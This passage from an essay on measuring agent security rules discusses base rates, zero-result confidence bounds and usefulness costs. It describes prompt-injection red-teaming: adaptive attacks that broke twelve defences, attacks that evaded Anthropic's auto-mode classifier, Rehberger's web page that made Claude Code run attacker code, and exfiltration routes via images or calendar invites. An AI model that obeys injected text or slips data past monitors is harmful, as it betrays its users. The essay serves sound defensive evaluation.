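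The test's outcome is whether a message leaks, which somebody can check. If the outcome were "better security", people could still disagree about whether the rule worked. They could also disagree if it were the number of attacks blocked, because a filter that blocks many attacks may still miss the one that matters. The test covers email assistants that read mail from outsiders, so the result would not automatically apply to coding agents.

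The alternative that a measure is compared with deserves the most thought, because it can determine whether the measure looks good. Auto mode looked excellent in Anthropic's experiment because it was compared with human approval, but it would look poor next to a sandbox that made dangerous commands harmless. A company should compare a rule with what it would actually do without that rule.

Some phrases make a claim impossible to test. Herley's example is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which lets anyone explain a lack of attacks by saying that the attackers weren't motivated enough. The label "best practice" can't be tested either, because it includes no claim about what happens to those who ignore the measure.

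### 2. Check incidents against a denominator

Willison's list of products that leaked data doesn't show how many systems had the trifecta and never leaked. To measure how much the trifecta raises the risk, a researcher needs to count all the agents, including those that didn't leak data.

Suppose that a company keeps records on 1,000 agents for a year. These numbers are invented:

| | Incident | No incident | Total | Share with an incident |
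|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 11 | 589 | 600 | 1.83% |
| Two or fewer | 1 | 399 | 400 | 0.25% |

The risk ratio is the first group's rate divided by the second's:

(11 / 600) / (1 / 400) = 7.3

An agent with all three properties was therefore about seven times as likely to have an incident, but only 1.8% of the agents that the rule flagged had one during the year. The rule does pick out riskier agents, but by applying it the company would also restrict the 98.2% of flagged agents that had no incident.

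If the restriction brought the flagged agents down to the lower rate, restricting 600 agents would prevent about 9.5 incidents, or one for every 63 agents restricted.

A list of the twelve breaches isn't enough to calculate the risk ratio or the 1.8%, because both also depend on the agents that aren't on the list. The list would show only that eleven of the breaches, or 92%, involved all three properties. It would be the same if the company had 11,000 agents with all three properties and 1,000 others, but the breach rate would then be 0.1% in both groups and the rule would be useless for predicting incidents.

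The ratio of 7.3 is also very uncertain, because it depends on a single incident among the 400. A second incident in that group would cut it to 3.7. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1, which would mean no difference, to more than 50.

Agents with all three properties may also do more work, which gives attackers more chances. Woods and Seymour describe a study of web hosting companies in which size explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators added another 3%. If the company's flagged agents each ran five times as many sessions as the others, the ratio per session would be about 1.5. The company should therefore count sessions as well as agents. It should also check that it logs both groups equally well, since an agent without logs may seem safe only because nobody can see what it did.

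### 3. Let the attackers adapt

Real incidents are rare, so most companies will also need to stage attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed in October 2025 that a fixed list of attacks is a poor test, by breaking most of twelve defences more than 90% of the time.

*New prompt injection papers* describes three ways researchers attacked the defences. In one, a model tried an attack, received the defended system's response and tried again, over 32 sessions of five rounds each. In another, one language model wrote candidate attacks while others judged which were worth developing further. The researchers also ran an online competition with a $20,000 prize, in which the 500 participants defeated every defence.

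The 90% figure applies to those twelve defences, not to the models of late 2026, some of which are much harder to attack. A tester should still have time to study the particular system, see what it does and revise the attack.

The tester should also keep some attacks back, because a retest using only attacks the developer has seen cannot show whether an improvement extends to new ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks attacking auto mode for Anthropic and shared a set of successful attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tried a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

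To test a rule about an agent's design, the tester should look for a condition that the developer miscounted. For the email assistant, the company could put a harmless marked file in the mailbox and challenge testers to get it to a server they control by any route. They might ignore the send tool and look for a picture, a calendar invitation or an approved service that could carry the file out.

A company can also run this test without the model. The tester writes a script that makes whatever tool calls an attacker would want, as if the model had already been hijacked. If the script can't get the marked file out, the limit that stopped it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

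In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) studied malicious users who attack a website through an AI agent, which is a different problem from prompt injection. They took 44 known flaws in web applications and tried to exploit each one, first by having a script call the website's tools directly and then by giving the task to an agent. With their standard set of tools, the agent stopped none of the attacks that the script could carry out. The share of flaws that remained exploitable ranged from 39% to 95% depending on the tools, while changing the agent moved it by at most 4.5 percentage points. If prompt injection follows a similar pattern, a company will learn more from testing its tools than from comparing models.

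### 4. Read a result of zero correctly

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had hired, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models running auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, and none succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. According to Willison, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

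As with Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox runs, a result of zero is compatible with a real success rate above zero. For *n* independent attempts, the usual upper bound is the success rate *p* at which a result of zero has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 720 attempts the bound is about 0.4%. At that success rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

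But the attempts probably weren't independent. A model that resists a scenario once will often resist it the other nine times, for the same reason. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information, so Trajectory Labs made only 72 independent tests and the bound is about 4%. The right bound for one of the Claude models is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much its behaviour varied between repeats. Yang and Hu also repeated their attacks, but they based their main results on the number of flaws exploited because repeated attempts on one flaw aren't independent samples.

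The zero success rate is also weak evidence that auto mode helped. With every permission check switched off, the same models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Even if it did nothing, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing zero successes. The result is stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the classifier stops them. OpenAI's Auto-review had more attacks to stop in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time without it and 5.8% with it, although OpenAI released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

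Both bounds apply only to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs chose. They don't cover later versions of the software or attackers who adapt to the system they're targeting. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and hadn't revised them for the newer models.

Soon after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack for Opus 5 running in that mode. The user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and the agent ran the attacker's code on the user's computer. Rehberger tried three versions five times each and succeeded in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In Rule of Two terms, the page was an untrusted input and the agent could change the state of the user's machine.

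Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, but they are enough to show that the bound of 0.4%, or even 4%, doesn't apply to this attack. Rehberger's finding doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, because the two tested different attacks.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called it a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That reasonably describes a detector, and is a good reason not to treat the result of 0 out of 720 as permission to give an agent all three properties.

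### 5. Measure the useful work that the rule prevents

An agent that does nothing will pass every security test, so a company should give restricted and unrestricted agents the same ordinary tasks and count how many each completes.

A design called CaMeL shows that strong protection need not make an agent much less useful. It separates the part of the agent that plans the work from the part that handles untrusted data, and it attaches permissions to each piece of data, so a stranger's text can't change the plan. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with security that its designers could prove. An undefended agent completed 84%, as Singh and Srinivasa report in their survey of earlier work. The difference is seven percentage points, or about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended agent could do.

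The average may hide a large loss on one kind of task. If all the failures came from tasks that required sending a report, a team that mainly sends reports would find the agent useless, as the users of Singh and Srinivasa's sandbox would have. Testers should therefore break the results down by task. Yang and Hu did something similar by listing 50 legitimate uses of their websites and checking which of them each set of tools still allowed. Some restrictions that stopped attacks also stopped legitimate work.

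A company should also measure how many tasks the agent completes while under attack, because a defence may raise that number. Progent, a system that checks each tool call against written rules, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When there was no attack, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks with Progent than without it (76.3% versus 79.4%). But it completed more tasks under attack (61.3% versus 54.0%), presumably because hostile text distracted it less often.

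Comparisons between people who chose their own settings are less reliable than randomized trials. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in its Team and Enterprise plans propose about 25% more code changes. The mode may well save time, but busy developers may also be more likely to turn it on. Random assignment, as used at UC San Diego Health, would separate the two explanations.

The company can then weigh the lost work against the incidents prevented. In the invented table, the two groups differed by 1.58 percentage points a year. If an incident costs $100,000 on average and the restriction caused the whole difference, restricting an agent saves about $1,580 a year. Losing one-twelfth of the work of an agent worth $20,000 a year would cost about $1,670, so the company would do slightly better not to restrict it. If an incident costs $1 million, the saving is about $15,800 and the restriction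 is clearly worthwhile. The result depends on the estimated average loss, which one very large incident could change greatly.

### 6. Decide in advance when the rule will end

The Rule of Two's expiry clause lacks a number, a date and someone to decide, but a company that adopts the rule can supply them. For the email assistant, the company could write that on 1 June 2027 it will review the ban on new recipients. It could lift the ban if outside testers who are free to adapt their attacks never succeed across a stated number of different scenarios.

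By the formula for zero results, testers need 299 independent scenarios without a success to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed, and 2,995 to show that fewer than 0.1% do. A company that finds it impractical to run 2,995 scenarios should accept that it can't yet show its assistant is that safe.

The company should also say what would make it end the rule early or tighten it. It might drop the rule if the restricted agents leak as often as the others, or tighten it if testers find a new way to get data out. Otherwise, as Herley warns, the company will add restrictions after bad news but never remove any after good news. It should test the rule again when it adopts a new model or tool, since the old results came from a different system.

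Predictions need dates for the same reason. "There will eventually be a major breach" can never be proved wrong. In an episode of the podcast *Screaming in the Cloud* released in August 2025, Willison predicted a major breach within six months. That period ended in early 2026, apparently without a theft by prompt injection that clearly fits his prediction.

Chen and colleagues mention a serious attack within that period. In September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group reportedly used Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets. Counting this attack would stretch Willison's prediction after the fact, because he warned about agents that strangers turn against their owners, and these spies were using the agent as their own tool.

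Willison also predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026. He was referring to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after earlier flights had returned safely despite a known fault. On 8 August 2026, he still treated the disaster as yet to happen and hoped to be wrong by the end of the year. As of early December, no publicly reported theft through prompt injection appears to have reached that scale, but the year has a few weeks left. The prediction also doesn't include a definition of a disaster, so people could disagree about whether serious damage by an agent that no attacker had hijacked should count.

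If the year ends without such a disaster, that won't affect the logic of the trifecta, which describes what a theft requires, not how often thefts happen. But two missed predictions would be some evidence that large attacks are rarer or harder than Willison thought, and companies should consider that when deciding how much useful work to give up. A better prediction for 2027 would set a minimum loss, such as $10 million, and count only losses caused by hostile text that an agent read. It would also include a probability and a judge other than Willison.
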